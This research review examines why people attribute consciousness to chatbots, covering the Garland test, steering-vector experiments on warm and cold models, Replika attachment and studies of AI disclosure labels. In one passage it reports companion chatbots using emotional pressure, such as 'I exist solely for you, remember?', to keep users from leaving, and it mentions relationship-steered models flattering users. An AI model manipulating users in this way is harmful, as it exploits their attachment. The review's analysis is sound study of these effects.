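A system passes the *Garland test* if a person who is fully aware that it is artificial still attributes consciousness to it. The Turing test, by contrast, depends on hiding what the machine is. The Garland test is named after Alex Garland, who wrote and directed the film *Ex Machina*. Shanahan (2015), in *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence*, quotes the line behind it: "The real test is to show you she is a robot" and then to see whether you still feel that she is conscious.

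Pollak, Shanahan and colleagues distinguish two versions. In the weak version, the person knows that the system is artificial but may not know how it works. In the strong version, they also have a reasonable technical understanding of how it works. A label saying that a system is artificial gives people the knowledge that the weak version requires, and an explanation of how it works moves them towards the strong one. In both versions, the result is about the person making the judgement, not the machine.

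Pollak and colleagues think current systems have already passed the test for a significant proportion of users around the world, but this depends on what counts as passing. The line in the film is about whether you still *feel* that the robot is conscious, which you could do while believing that it is not. On that reading, a system passes if a user has only a persistent impression that it is conscious. A stricter reading would require the user to treat its consciousness as a serious possibility, as Dawkins does.

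Pollak and colleagues' comparison with open-label placebos has the same ambiguity. Some patients improve after taking a pill that their doctor has told them contains no drug, which they present as a parallel case of knowledge failing to cancel a psychological effect. But patients can feel better without believing that the pill contains a drug. The parallel therefore supports the idea that users can feel understood by a chatbot they consider mindless, but not the idea that they will go on believing it has a mind.

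They also cite Nass and Moon's work as a reason to doubt that people can switch off their tendency to see agents. This relies on the second premise, although Nass and Moon did not explain social behaviour that way.

In the *anti-Garland test*, the AI repeatedly states that it is not conscious. It passes if the user still believes both that it is conscious and that it is trying to mislead them about this. This is a very demanding standard, since the AI fails if the user instead blames the company for making it deny its feelings, or thinks it is honestly mistaken. Pollak and colleagues cite a Guardian headline according to which Dawkins concluded that AI is conscious "even if it doesn't know it". That would be a case of believing an AI is conscious despite its denials, without suspecting deceit.

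The anti-Garland test identifies a way for denials to backfire. A user who already suspects that a chatbot has a mind may take its denial as an attempt to deceive. Deceiving someone requires an intention, so the user may count the denial as further evidence of a mind. Pollak and colleagues describe the test but don't report how many people would pass it.

### Do politeness and perceived consciousness go together?

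If being polite to a chatbot involves attributing a mind to it, people who see more consciousness in a chatbot should generally be more polite to it. *Do you say "please" to ChatGPT?*, a study by Hu, Wang and colleagues published in January 2026 in the *International Journal of Human-Computer Interaction*, measured both. According to Mehta and colleagues, 25 students from one university talked to ChatGPT by text and by voice, and with voice they gave it significantly higher scores for consciousness and used more markers of politeness.

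The second premise predicts this result, but the result does not establish a link between the two outcomes, because voice may have raised each one separately. *The Humanizing Voice*, a set of experiments on people's opinions of each other, found that someone we disagree with seems more mentally capable when we hear them than when we read the same words. A voice could make ChatGPT seem more conscious for a similar reason. People may also say "please" more often than they type it simply because they learned the habit in speech and saying it takes less effort. Both averages would then rise even if the students who saw the most consciousness in ChatGPT were no politer than the others.

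Finding out would require comparing people with one another, and Mehta and colleagues do not report a correlation across individuals. With a sample of only 25, a correlation would have to be about 0.4 or more to reach statistical significance, so the experiment could easily miss a weaker one.

Politeness can also change while people's knowledge of their partner stays the same. Mehta and colleagues describe an experiment by Lazebnik, Zalmanson and Mokryn (2025) with 1,684 participants, in which politeness declined faster over a session with an AI than with a human. Human-like avatars slowed the decline. Participants may have gradually seen less of a mind in the AI, or politeness may be a habit that fades unless something, such as a face, sustains it. The experiment measured behaviour, so it does not favour either explanation.

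Bluntness is also a poor sign of whether people believe a chatbot has a mind. Shao and colleagues classified a conversation as blunt if the user gave terse commands and did not acknowledge Claude's output, but some people treat their coworkers the same way without doubting that those coworkers are conscious.

A better experiment would keep the voice the same and change what people believe. Half the participants could read a scientist's argument that ChatGPT may be conscious, and the other half an argument that it is not. Everyone would then do the same task. If the first group said "please" more often, belief would be affecting courtesy. The second premise is false for some social behaviour, such as swearing at a car, and has not yet been shown to be true for courtesy to chatbots.

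### What the accounts predict about disclosure

The five accounts can all be true of different people, or of one person at different times. They differ in what disclosure could change. The predictions below are for a user who already knows the chatbot is an AI. They follow from each account, but its proponents may not have made them.

| Account | Label: "This is an AI" | Denial: "I have no feelings" | Explanation of how it works |
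|---|---|---|---|
| Habit without belief | Little change in courtesy, unless the label interrupts the routine. No belief to correct. | Little change, because the chatbot still gives the same social cues. | Little change in courtesy, even if the user understands it fully. |
| Quick impression | Little change. The user already rejects the impression. | Firmer disbelief, but the chatbot still seems conscious. Saying "I" may strengthen the impression. | Firmer disbelief. The impression and emotional presence mostly remain. |
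| Make-believe | Little change, though a badly timed label may spoil the mood. | Emotional presence drops while the chatbot is out of character, then recovers when play resumes. | Little change, as with a viewer who knows how films are made. |
| Intentional stance | Little change, because the stance works for machines too. | Little change, because the stance never required feeling. | Attributed agency changes where the explanation improves predictions, for example about what the chatbot remembers. |
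| Literal belief | Little change, because the user believes that an AI is conscious. | Belief weakens if the user trusts the denial. It may strengthen if the user suspects deceit. | Belief weakens if the explanation answers the user's reasons. A biased believer explains it away. |

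## How attributions of mind form and last

The five accounts describe what may be going on in someone who thanks a chatbot or feels understood by it. They don't explain why one user sees a mind in ChatGPT and another user of the same model doesn't, or whether the first will still see one in a month. This matters for disclosure because, if attribution depends on how a chatbot is built or how long someone uses it, attribution can grow even in a person who has known all along that the chatbot is an AI.

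### Three sources of anthropomorphism

*On seeing human* (Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo, 2007) presents the most widely used theory of why people anthropomorphise some things and not others, and why some people do it more than others. It proposes three causes: what people know about humans, their wish to understand what something is doing, and their wish for company.

People know a great deal about how humans think and feel. Epley and his co-authors use the term *elicited agent knowledge* for the part of this knowledge that something brings to mind. They expect people to apply that knowledge to a nonhuman thing when it comes to mind easily and seems to fit. Unlike a spreadsheet, a chatbot that writes "I was worried about you" immediately brings human worry to mind.

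*Effectance motivation* is the wish to explain and understand the behaviour of other agents. A user who gets two different answers to the same question may explain the difference by concluding that the chatbot "changed its mind". *Sociality motivation* is the desire for contact, so people who feel cut off from others should be more likely to see a machine as a companion. Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, describe a 2008 experiment that supports this. Researchers told some participants that they were the type to end up alone, and those participants then attributed more mind to technology.

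Although the theory predates modern chatbots, it implies that labelling a chatbot as a machine could weaken an attribution of mind without removing it. The label could make knowledge about humans seem less applicable to the chatbot, so people would anthropomorphise it less. But the label would not reduce a user's wish to understand the chatbot or to have someone to talk to, so its effect should vary from person to person.

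### What makes a reply seem conscious

Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo were writing about anthropomorphism in general. Comșa notes that few researchers have looked directly at what makes an AI seem conscious. An exception is Kang, Yun and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Features that Shape Perceived Consciousness in Large Language Model-based AI*. They took 99 passages from conversations with Claude 3 Opus, an older Anthropic model, and three researchers scored each passage from 1 to 5 on eight features:

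- reflecting on itself and its internal states
- expressing emotions of its own
- empathy
- logical reasoning
- knowledge
- fluency
- unexpectedness
- expressing a distinct point of view

The researchers then asked 123 adults in South Korea to rate how conscious the AI seemed in each passage. The participants knew that an AI had written the text. For each participant, Kang and colleagues calculated how much each feature raised or lowered the ratings when the other features stayed the same. The eight features together predicted ratings better than chance for 82 of the 123 participants.

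Self-reflection was a significant predictor of consciousness ratings for 39 of these 82 people and emotional expression for 35, and both mainly raised the ratings. Knowledge was also a significant predictor for 39 people, but it mainly lowered the ratings. When Kang and colleagues grouped participants by what influenced them, they found seven groups. Fluent language counted in favour of consciousness in one group and against it in another.

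Comșa finds the result for knowledge surprising, because competence usually makes something seem more humanlike, and suggests that very high or alien intelligence may have the opposite effect. This would fit the three-factor theory, since a reply packed with facts reads more like an encyclopaedia than like someone talking, so what we know about people seems less applicable to it.

The results for self-reflection and emotion are harder to interpret because Kang and colleagues selected passages rather than rewriting them. They defined self-reflection as recognising oneself as a distinct entity and gaining insight into one's internal states. In passages that score highly on this, Claude's output is probably about its own mind. Participants may have been responding to that topic rather than to a reflective style, or they may have taken the statements as testimony. A better test would compare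 two versions of the same reply, one with the self-reflection and one without.

Empathy towards the user, which someone seeking support might care about most, was not among the main predictors of how conscious a chatbot seemed. A chatbot could therefore make people feel understood without seeming much more conscious. Describing its own sadness could make it seem more conscious without making it more helpful.

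Cox, Martin-Lise and colleagues (2026), in *Watching AI Think*, varied a single feature, the passage labelled "thinking" that many chatbots now display before they answer. They had 234 adults in the United States tell a chatbot about a habit they wanted to change and about a recent situation that had upset them. Before the chatbot answered, one group saw a panel with a statement about offering empathy and "a safe and supportive environment", another saw a statement about giving expert, evidence-based guidance, and a third saw no thinking. The researchers used the same instructions to generate the advice for all three groups.

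Participants who saw the emotionally supportive thinking rated the chatbot's empathy at 55.6 out of 100, compared with 45.8 among those who saw no thinking. They also rated it as warmer (4.7 versus 4.0 on a seven-point scale). The thinking stayed on screen for five seconds, so the pause could explain some of the difference. One participant wrote that the pause "made the conversation feel more real and human". But participants who saw thinking about expertise waited just as long and found the chatbot less emotionally responsive than the supportive-thinking group did (39.2 versus 49.1), so the words must have mattered too. Some participants called the supportive thinking "patronizing" or fake.

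At the end of the study, participants answered questions about their belief in chatbot feelings, and the three groups did not differ. Cox and colleagues did not measure whether the chatbot seemed conscious. The displayed thinking seems to have increased emotional presence without changing belief, though the study took only about ten minutes and could have missed a small change. Developers introduced these displays partly for transparency, but here one worked as a social cue, which is awkward for anyone who hopes that more information about a system will make it seem less like a person.

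### How many people think AI is conscious

Colombatto and Fleming's 2024 survey is still the usual source for the claim that most people see consciousness in chatbots. Kang and colleagues report that 67% of its respondents thought there was some possibility that ChatGPT was conscious. This figure is now mainly of historical interest because it concerns a much earlier ChatGPT. It could also include people who thought a conscious chatbot was very unlikely. Comșa cites a 2023 study in which a majority attributed at least some degree of consciousness to the language model GPT-3, a voice chatbot and a robot vacuum cleaner. A majority for ChatGPT is not very informative if the question is worded so that most people would also attribute some consciousness to a vacuum cleaner.

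Fewer people agree when asked whether conscious AI exists now. In a representative survey of US adults by Anthis and colleagues (2025), which Comșa also cites, about 20% said that sentient AI already existed. Even this doesn't show how many people believe that the chatbot they use is sentient, because a respondent could be thinking of a secret system in a laboratory.

Kang and colleagues asked their Korean participants how likely it was that Claude 3 Opus was conscious. On a scale from 1 to 5, 46% answered 4 or 5 and 9% answered 1. The researchers write that over 90% thought AI could be conscious in some way, a figure that includes those who answered only 2. The participants had just rated 99 passages for signs of consciousness, which may have made AI consciousness seem more plausible.

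Those figures are about what AI is or might be, not how it seems to people. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) cites global surveys in which a third of people had felt that an AI seemed conscious. If this is the 36.3% from the poll that Agnew described, it overstates how many people felt this way, because it also includes people who only felt understood.

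Across the surveys, people who are more familiar with AI attribute more consciousness to it. *Attribution of consciousness to non-human animals* reports this for the United States. In Korea, Kang and colleagues found that participants rated Claude as more likely to be conscious the more often they used chatbots (a correlation of 0.31) and the better they understood how language models are trained and work (0.34). If people attributed consciousness to AI simply out of ignorance, the second correlation should be negative. However, the correlations cannot show whether using chatbots leads people to see consciousness in them, or whether people who already find the idea plausible are keener to use and read about chatbots. To find out, researchers have to run experiments in which they assign what each participant uses and for how long.

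### Four weeks with a relationship-seeking model

In 2025, Kirk and colleagues at the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute made versions of Llama 3.1 70B, a model that anyone can download and modify. The versions differed in how strongly their replies encouraged a relationship with the user.

They did so with a *steering vector*. Each layer of a language model turns text into a long list of numbers, called activations. Kirk and colleagues trained a second list of numbers, *v*, which made warm, relationship-building replies more probable when added to the activations of one layer, and less probable when subtracted. They multiplied *v* by a dose, λ, of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1 before adding it. At a dose of 1, the model's replies included jokes, simulated emotion, claims of lived experience and personal disclosures, while at −1 they were cold and formal. Written instructions could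 have produced similar styles, but a user can often override them by typing something like "act more like a tool". Steering proved much harder to override.

The researchers recruited 2,028 adults, chosen to be representative of the UK population, to talk to one of these versions for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They randomly assigned the version, the topic (emotional matters or government policy), and whether the model had a memory of earlier conversations. Of the 1,996 people who had at least one conversation, 1,820 completed the final session. Participants had signed up to talk to an AI and answered weekly questions about "this AI assistant", so they would have learned nothing from a label saying it was one.

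At the end, participants rated how conscious AI assistants seem during interactions, and whether these assistants are "actually conscious or sentient in a fundamental sense". Kirk and colleagues combined the second rating with four others, on whether AI has emotions, is aware of its own existence, feels upset when insulted and feels pleased when thanked. The table compares the two relationship-seeking versions with the two relationship-avoiding ones, on scales from 0 to 100.

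| Outcome | Relationship-seeking minus relationship-avoiding | Change during the four weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Engaging to talk to | +7.4 | Fell by 0.17 per session with relationship-seeking versions, rose by 0.19 with relationship-avoiding ones |
| Feeling understood and connected | +10.3 | Fell by 1.7 per week overall, faster with relationship-seeking versions |
| Sadness when the week's conversations ended | +6.0 | Rose by 1.9 per week overall, faster with relationship-seeking versions |
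| More like a friend than a tool | +14.5 | No clear change after the first week |
| AI assistants seem conscious | +11.0 | Asked only at the end |
| AI assistants are conscious | +4.9 | Asked only at the end |

The model's manner had more than twice as much effect on whether AI seemed conscious to people as on whether they believed it was. At the end, most participants still thought that AI is not conscious. Their answers about whether AI seemed conscious correlated weakly with their answers to the five questions about whether it is (0.28 to 0.30), while those five correlated more strongly with one another (0.56 to 0.72). So people treat the two as different questions, as the comparison with an optical illusion would suggest. But their beliefs also shifted, which should not happen with an illusion that people see through.

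Belief that the chatbot was actually conscious rose in a roughly straight line from the coldest version to the warmest, even though people found the moderate dose of 0.5 most engaging and became most attached to it. The full dose put some of them off.

The 11.0 and 4.9 points are differences between warm and cold versions. Kirk and colleagues did not ask about consciousness before the study, so the warm versions may have raised these ratings, the cold ones may have lowered them, or both. It is also unclear which part of the warm manner was responsible. The most direct possibility is that the claims of emotion and lived experience persuaded some people, which would agree with the Korean results. But steering the model towards relationships also made it much more likely to agree with and flatter users, which may have contributed. Talking about emotional topics also made AI seem 5.4 points more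 conscious than talking about policy did, and using a model with a memory made it seem 4.5 points more conscious than using one without.

### One session and twenty

A separate group of 1,506 people had a single 30- to 40-minute session with one of the same five versions and answered the consciousness questions about a month later. Among them, relationship-seeking versions raised belief in actual consciousness by 0.9 points, which was not statistically significant. Kirk and colleagues conclude that people generalise from one AI to AI systems as a whole only after repeated conversations.

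That is plausible, but the comparison has two weaknesses. First, both groups came from the same pool of volunteers, but the researchers did not randomly assign them to the month-long study or the single session, and those willing to talk to an AI every weekday for a month may be more open to it. Second, people in the month-long study gave their opinions straight after their last conversation, while the others gave theirs a month after their only one. A single session might have raised belief for a day or two, and the effect of four weeks might also have faded a month later. The study therefore shows a difference in belief after a month of use, but not that it would have lasted once use stopped, which the researchers could have settled by asking the month-long group again later.

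In the weekly ratings, people found the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones in the first session, but by the twentieth the gap had shrunk to 4 points. Feeling understood also declined, while sadness at parting grew. Kirk and colleagues compare this to how people can keep wanting something they enjoy less and less. About 23% of participants grew sadder at parting while liking the model less, and the researchers estimate that relationship-seeking versions produced one extra case of this pattern for every 23 people who used them.

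The increase in sadness may not mean that participants saw a mind in the model. Most of it came in the final week, when they were about to lose daily access and so had more reason to be sad than on earlier Fridays. People can also miss a pleasant daily routine without thinking that the model has a mind.

At the end of the study, the researchers told participants that they would shut down the servers, and let them either say goodbye to the AI or finish immediately. Saying goodbye took time and earned no extra money, but 44% did. These participants had also reported more sadness at parting than the others (65.6 compared with 35.9). After a single session, the odds of saying goodbye were about half as high, which corresponds to roughly 28% of people. This counts against the novelty account, though the same caution about comparing the two groups applies.

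A goodbye is still only a social behaviour. People also said goodbye to the coldest version at a raised rate, so on average the relationship-seeking versions did not receive significantly more goodbyes than the relationship-avoiding ones. Some people may have been curious about how a formal machine would respond to being switched off. Of those who said goodbye to the coldest version, 15.8% felt more negative about it afterwards, perhaps because they had hoped for a warmer reply. The figure was no more than 3.5% for any other version.

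The doses in this experiment were not far from what people encounter in ordinary use. Kirk and colleagues also tested 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that relationship-seeking rose steadily over that period. The median model from 2025 matched a dose of 0.28, between the unmodified Llama and the dose that produced the most attachment.

### Who sees a person in Replika

Guingrich and Graziano kept the chatbot the same, rather than steering it, and looked at differences between users. They randomly assigned 183 people either to chat with Replika or to play word games such as Wordle for at least ten minutes a day over 21 days. The study was completed by 155 people, 78 of them in the Replika group. Compared with word games, Replika had no significant effect on loneliness, social health or people's own assessment of how the activity had affected their relationships.

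Before learning which activity they would do, participants rated how much they wanted company, support or someone to talk to "right now". Among those who then used Replika, people who had wanted this more anthropomorphised the chatbot more, on a scale that covered experience, agency, consciousness and human likeness (a correlation of 0.40). Among those who played word games, the correlation was only 0.07, although some of them apparently did anthropomorphise the games, perhaps by thinking of the game as an opponent.

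This supports the idea that a desire for contact leads people to anthropomorphise. It also suggests that the desire matters more than a lack of company, because loneliness at the start did not predict how much people anthropomorphised Replika (0.03). Guingrich and Graziano point out that people who have been lonely for a long time may come to distrust others and stop looking for contact, so they might not seek it from a chatbot either. But the researchers did not vary how much people wanted company, so something else about those people could explain the link. With 78 people, the true correlation between wanting company and anthropomorphising could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.6.

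Some of the attribution also came from beliefs users already held. In one of Guingrich and Graziano's statistical models, people who thought on the first day that AI has agency or consciousness later anthropomorphised Replika more. The researchers first measured how people saw Replika after a week of use, so they could not tell how much of this perception the chatbot created.

People who anthropomorphised Replika more also reported that it had a larger effect on their relationships with family and friends (0.52), mostly for the better. But they did not score differently on a separate 18-item scale of social health. The scale may not have detected a real effect, or people who see Replika as a friend may be more inclined to think it has done them good.

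An earlier survey of committed users found the same connection. In *Chatbots as Social Companions*, Guingrich and Graziano (2023) questioned 82 regular Replika users, recruited through a Reddit forum for the app, and 135 people who did not use companion chatbots. The users tended to think the relationship was good for their social lives, while non-users expected it to be harmful. In both groups, people who saw the chatbot as more conscious and humanlike had a better opinion of it. The forum's members were probably keener than the average user and less likely to have been disappointed by Replika. Still, if people value Replika partly because they see a mind in it, they have a motive to keep seeing one.

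### Grief for a changed chatbot

Some of these relationships ended abruptly in 2023, when Luka, the company behind Replika, removed erotic conversation from the app for everyone. Italy's authorities had acted against Replika because children might see sexual content. Guingrich and Graziano recount that people in romantic relationships with their chatbots were now told that their suggestions were gross and distasteful. Many felt that the chatbot's personality had changed, and to some the change felt like a real breakup.

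De Freitas (2026), in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, summarises research he did with several colleagues on this episode. They compared Reddit posts from before and after the change, and did the same for when OpenAI replaced GPT-4 with GPT-5 in ChatGPT. Both changes made users angry, but Replika users expressed more sadness, used more language suggesting poor mental health, and wrote more often that they had lost their companion's persona altogether. In both communities, people who had described the chatbot as an attachment partner were more likely to long for its earlier version.

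People who post on Reddit after an unpopular update are likely to be the most upset, so their posts cannot show how common such grief was. The researchers also asked Replika users how they would feel about losing various things. The users did not expect to be noticeably more disappointed at losing their companion than at losing a favourite app, brand, game character, voice assistant or car. They did expect to mourn it more than any of these, though less than a beloved pet.

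Replika's users could still talk to a chatbot with the same name in the same app, so they must have been mourning a particular character. Their mourning is strong evidence that the character felt emotionally present to them, but weaker evidence that they believed it was conscious, since people also cry over characters in films. The comparison with a pet hints at such a belief, because people do think pets have feelings, but the survey measured mourning and not whether users thought the chatbot had a mind.

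Companies can also design a chatbot to make leaving difficult. De Freitas cites an audit of five companion platforms, all of which used emotional pressure when users tried to end a conversation. One message read, "I exist solely for you, remember?" In an experiment, such messages kept people talking longer. De Freitas suggests they work by making the chatbot seem distressed, so the user wants to look after it. Someone who stays for that reason is responding to the chatbot's apparent capacity to suffer, even if they wouldn't say in a survey that it can.

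### Change without a change in knowledge

Knowing that a chatbot is an AI does not determine how much of a mind someone sees in it. The people who spent a month with a warm version of Llama and those who spent it with a cold version all knew they were talking to an AI, but the two groups ended the month with different views on whether AI seems conscious and whether it is. Replika's users also knew what Replika was, and how much of a person they saw in it depended partly on how much they wanted company.

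This is evidence against the simplest version of the view that people attribute minds to chatbots out of ignorance, but it doesn't show that labels are useless. Like the politeness experiment, the study by Kirk and colleagues had no group that didn't know it was dealing with a machine, so it couldn't measure the effect of knowing. A warm, joking model may also make it easier to forget that one is talking to an AI, in which case a reminder could reduce the difference between the warm and cold versions.

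Within half an hour, researchers can show participants a disclosure label, have them talk to a chatbot once, and measure whether the label changes their first impression. If belief in an AI's consciousness builds up over weeks of use, researchers would need a longer experiment to find out whether the label slows it.

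## Labels that say "this is an AI"

Unlike the four-week study of warm and cold chatbots, other experiments have varied what people knew about their partner by putting different labels on the same messages. In some, an AI label makes people feel less close to their partner or less understood, and in others it changes almost nothing. Much of this apparent conflict comes from differences in what the experiments compared the label with.

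In the more common design, researchers tell half of the participants that a message comes from an AI and the other half that it comes from a person. The difference between the groups shows how much believing that their partner is human affects people's responses. In the other design, half of the participants see an AI label and the rest see no label. The difference then shows the effect of adding the label, which depends on how many people would have mistaken the AI for a person without it.

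Some simple arithmetic connects the two designs. Suppose that, without a label, a share *p* of users would think they were talking to a person. A label corrects them, and the correction changes their feelings by an amount *C*. The other users already know that their partner is an AI. For them the label can only draw attention to the fact, which changes their feelings by an amount *A*. The average effect of adding the label is then:

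*p* × *C* + (1 − *p*) × *A*

Comparing "AI" with "human" gives an estimate of *C*. If half of the users are mistaken, the label's average effect includes half of *C*. If only 2% are mistaken, correcting them can hardly change the average, so the label's effect is almost entirely *A*. For someone like the 31-year-old man who called ChatGPT "just a computer program", only *A* matters.

### "AI" compared with "human"

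Kleinert and colleagues had 334 students in Germany answer eight personal questions, such as one about their most treasured memory, and read a partner's answer to each. The researchers had collected the partners' answers in advance, some from other students and some from the language model PaLM 2. They told some participants that the partner was a person and others that it was an AI, regardless of the answers' actual source. Participants showed how close they felt to the partner by choosing one of nine pictures of two circles, which ranged from less to more overlap.

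Closeness at the end of the conversation averaged 3.72 with the AI label and 4.17 with the human label, a difference of about a quarter of a standard deviation. People who believed their partner was an AI still came to feel closer to it during the conversation, by 1.03 points, compared with 1.21 points for the human label.

Subtracting the growth from the final ratings gives starting ratings of about 2.69 and 2.96 for the two groups. So 0.27 points of the final 0.45-point gap existed before the first personal question, when participants had only exchanged names, ages, home towns and subjects of study. The remaining 0.18 points developed during the conversation. Kleinert and colleagues did not test whether closeness grew more slowly with the AI label, and their confidence intervals suggest that a difference of 0.18 could easily be due to chance. The label seems to have worked mainly by making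 people more reserved from the start.

The experiment may also overstate the effect of labelling an ordinary chatbot. PaLM 2 had answered as a series of fictional 25-year-old students, so participants who saw the AI label read about a home town and treasured memories that an AI could not have. Some of them may have felt less close because the answers were obviously untrue. The label lowered closeness by about 0.7 points when the model had written the answers and by about 0.2 when a student had, though this difference, too, could be due to chance.

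Experiments on empathy have found somewhat larger effects. Rubin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy*, report nine studies with 6,282 people. Participants described an emotional situation of their own and read a reply written by a language model. Those who thought a person had written it found it more empathic and supportive than those who thought an AI had, and they felt more positive emotions and fewer negative ones after reading it.

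A Stanford student repeated the first of these studies for a class (Zhao, 2025, *Replication of Study 1a by Rubin et al. (2025, Nature Human Behaviour)*). Participants waited 60 seconds, believing that either an AI or another participant was writing a reply. The original study found a difference in empathy ratings of *d* = 0.34. Zhao used a different model and found a difference of 0.47 among 272 people. Zhao's participants gave the reply an average rating of 9.2 out of 10 when it was labeled as human and 8.5 when it was labeled as AI, so they still found it very empathic when they thought an AI had written it.

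This seems to conflict with the meta-analysis by Zhou and colleagues, which found no overall difference in rapport and empathy between human and artificial partners. But its studies go back to 2003, long before chatbots could write such replies. Rubin and colleagues also gave both groups replies from the same source, which makes the effect of the label easier to isolate.

*Seeking Empathy in the Age of AI*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes a review in which the psychologist Desmond Ong and his colleagues call this drop the "AI penalty". They contrast it with an "AI advantage", which is that people often prefer a model's replies when they don't know the source. *AI can help people feel heard* (Yin, Jia and Wakslak, 2024) separated the two effects by varying both who wrote a message and who the recipient thought had written it. AI messages made people feel more heard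 than human ones, but people felt less heard when they believed a message came from AI. The two effects roughly cancelled out when the labels were accurate. *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* (Ovsyannikova, de Mello and Inzlicht, 2025) reports that participants in that experiment then felt equally heard by the AI and by people. A truthful label can therefore reduce the emotional presence of an AI's message and still leave it equal to that of a person's message.

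### Two null results

Some experiments have found no difference between the effects of human and AI labels. In 2018, Ho, Hancock and Miner had people discuss either facts or feelings with a partner introduced as a chatbot or a person. *Replika in the Metaverse* reports that the sample was 98 people and that those who confided in the supposed chatbot benefited as much, emotionally and otherwise, as those who confided in a person.

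With about 49 people for each kind of partner, that experiment had only about a 40% chance of detecting an effect as large as the one in the first study by Rubin and colleagues. It also measured a different outcome, whether people felt better. Putting troubles into words can make people feel better whatever they think of the listener, as writing in a diary might. The result suggests that a label does not ruin the benefit of confiding, but it isn't good evidence that people find an AI as understanding as a person.

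In *10 questions to fall in love with a chatbot*, Szczuka, Mühl and colleagues (2026) had 307 people read ten answers on a potential partner's dating profile. A language model had written all the answers, but the profile presented the partner as either a human or an AI. The label had no significant effect on closeness or intimate interest, while the perceived quality and human-likeness of the answers mattered. If the groups were equal in size, the experiment could reliably detect only effects of about *d* = 0.32 or larger, so it does not contradict the smaller effect that Kleinert and colleagues found. Participants also only read a profile, which differs from having someone answer them.

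### Why the same words seem less caring

The AI penalty may have more than one cause. A person who learns that a reply came from an AI may attribute less mind to its source, conclude that nobody felt anything while writing it, and so find it less empathic. Another explanation, described by the Association for Psychological Science, is that people value empathy partly for the effort it takes. A chatbot doesn't give up time and energy to listen, as a friend does. Someone could therefore discount a chatbot's sympathy without changing their opinion of what it can feel.

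The details of the penalty fit both explanations. Rubin and colleagues found that it came mainly from replies that emphasised caring about participants and sharing their emotions. In Zhao's replication, the label clearly changed ratings of shared feeling and care, but its effect on ratings of understanding was smaller and not statistically significant. We would expect this if people credit machines with some agency but little experience. However, caring about someone also demands more of a person than understanding them does, so we would expect much the same pattern if people value empathy for what it demands of the person giving it.

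Research on medical advice points to a more general distrust. In Reis and colleagues' *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice* (2024), people rated advice with an AI label as less empathic (*d* = 0.27) and less reliable (*d* = 0.28) than the same advice with a human label. A source does not need feelings to be reliable, so the label seems to have lowered people's opinion of more than the advice's empathy. Ratings of how easy the advice was to understand stayed the same.

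Advice that supposedly came from a human with the help of AI was rated no more empathic than advice from an AI alone. Similarly, Rubin and colleagues found that among participants who believed a person had replied to them, the more they suspected, without prompting, that the person had used AI, the less empathic they found the reply. In both cases, a human who could feel was supposedly still involved, so doubts about machine feeling cannot fully explain the lower ratings. People may have thought that the human had made less effort, or that the words were not really the human's own. Zhao tested for the same effect of suspicion and did not find a significant one, but had far fewer participants.

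So a drop in perceived empathy is evidence about emotional presence, but it doesn't reliably show how much of a mind people think the chatbot has.

### When the label makes an argument less convincing

Believing that a partner is human can also make an argument more persuasive, though results are mixed. In *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026) had people who believed a COVID-19 conspiracy theory debate it for three rounds with Claude Sonnet 4. They told one group that the partner was an AI and another that it was a communication student, a journalist or a social worker in training. A control group talked to the model about the fire department.

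The AI label made the debates less persuasive. Participants' confidence in the theory fell by about 7 points out of 100 when they thought they were debating an AI and by about 13 when they thought they were debating a person. They also considered the AI less neutral and more of a threat to their freedom to make up their own minds. The researchers had expected the label to help, because people might be less afraid of losing face in front of a machine and so argue back less.

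Some of this difference may come from who remained in the experiment. Ballot and colleagues excluded 87 people from the human-label group, nearly a third of it, for doubting that their partner was human. The 182 who remained had all accepted a false story about their partner, so they may be easier to persuade in general. Ballot and colleagues did not filter the AI-label group this way. The difference may also come from the replies, which imitated a human style in both groups and may have seemed odd or rude coming from an AI.

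An earlier experiment by Boissin and colleagues used almost the same method and found that the label made no difference. Its participants could choose any conspiracy theory, whereas those in the newer experiment had to choose one about COVID-19. Ballot and colleagues suggest that people pay more attention to the source when the subject affects them personally, and that people have become warier of chatbots since the earlier experiment. Either explanation could be right, but because the experiments differed in both topic and date, comparing them cannot show which.

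### "AI" compared with no label

Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026, requires providers of chatbots and other AI systems that interact directly with people to ensure that users know they are interacting with an AI. It does not specify what the notice should look like.

Without such a notice, someone who opens ChatGPT or Replika would see no label, rather than a false claim that the chatbot is a person. Experiments that use false human labels therefore overstate what Article 50 can change for these users. They are more relevant where a user would otherwise be fooled, perhaps by a customer service chatbot with an ordinary first name. People can be fooled this way, since GPT-4.5 often passed for a person in the Turing test when it was instructed to play one.

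Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, tested this kind of notice in the last week of July, just before the rule took effect. They had 1,500 British adults exchange two to six rounds of messages with a chatbot built on OpenAI's GPT-5.6. The chatbot argued for one of 60 policies on behalf of a campaign, and its instructions were to persuade people with facts without revealing that goal. The control group saw an ordinary chat window. A second group first saw a card with the European Commission's "AI generated" badge and a statement that their chat partner was an AI chatbot, not a person. This group could not click past the card for ten seconds, and banners above and below the messages repeated the statement throughout the chat.

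Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points out of 100 in the control group and by 13.1 in the group shown the label. Adjusting for people's earlier views reduced the difference to 0.06 points. People shown the label rated the chatbot 1.35 points warmer on a scale from 0 to 100, with a 90% interval from −0.96 to 3.65.

This result is more informative than an ordinary failure to find a difference. Before collecting the data, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr specified that an effect would have to reach 3.7 points for persuasion and 5.2 for warmth to count as meaningful. Their tests ruled out effects that large in either direction. If the label reduced warmth at all, it was probably by no more than about one point.

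This is probably because people already knew they were talking to an AI. At the end, 98% of the control group said so, compared with 99% of those who had seen the label. In the control group, 29.5% even remembered seeing a label, although there had been none. So *p* in the arithmetic above was at most 0.02, and even if correcting a mistaken user lowered warmth by 20 points, the average would have fallen by only 0.4. The experiment measured *A*, the effect of drawing attention to a known fact, which was close to zero for warmth and persuasion.

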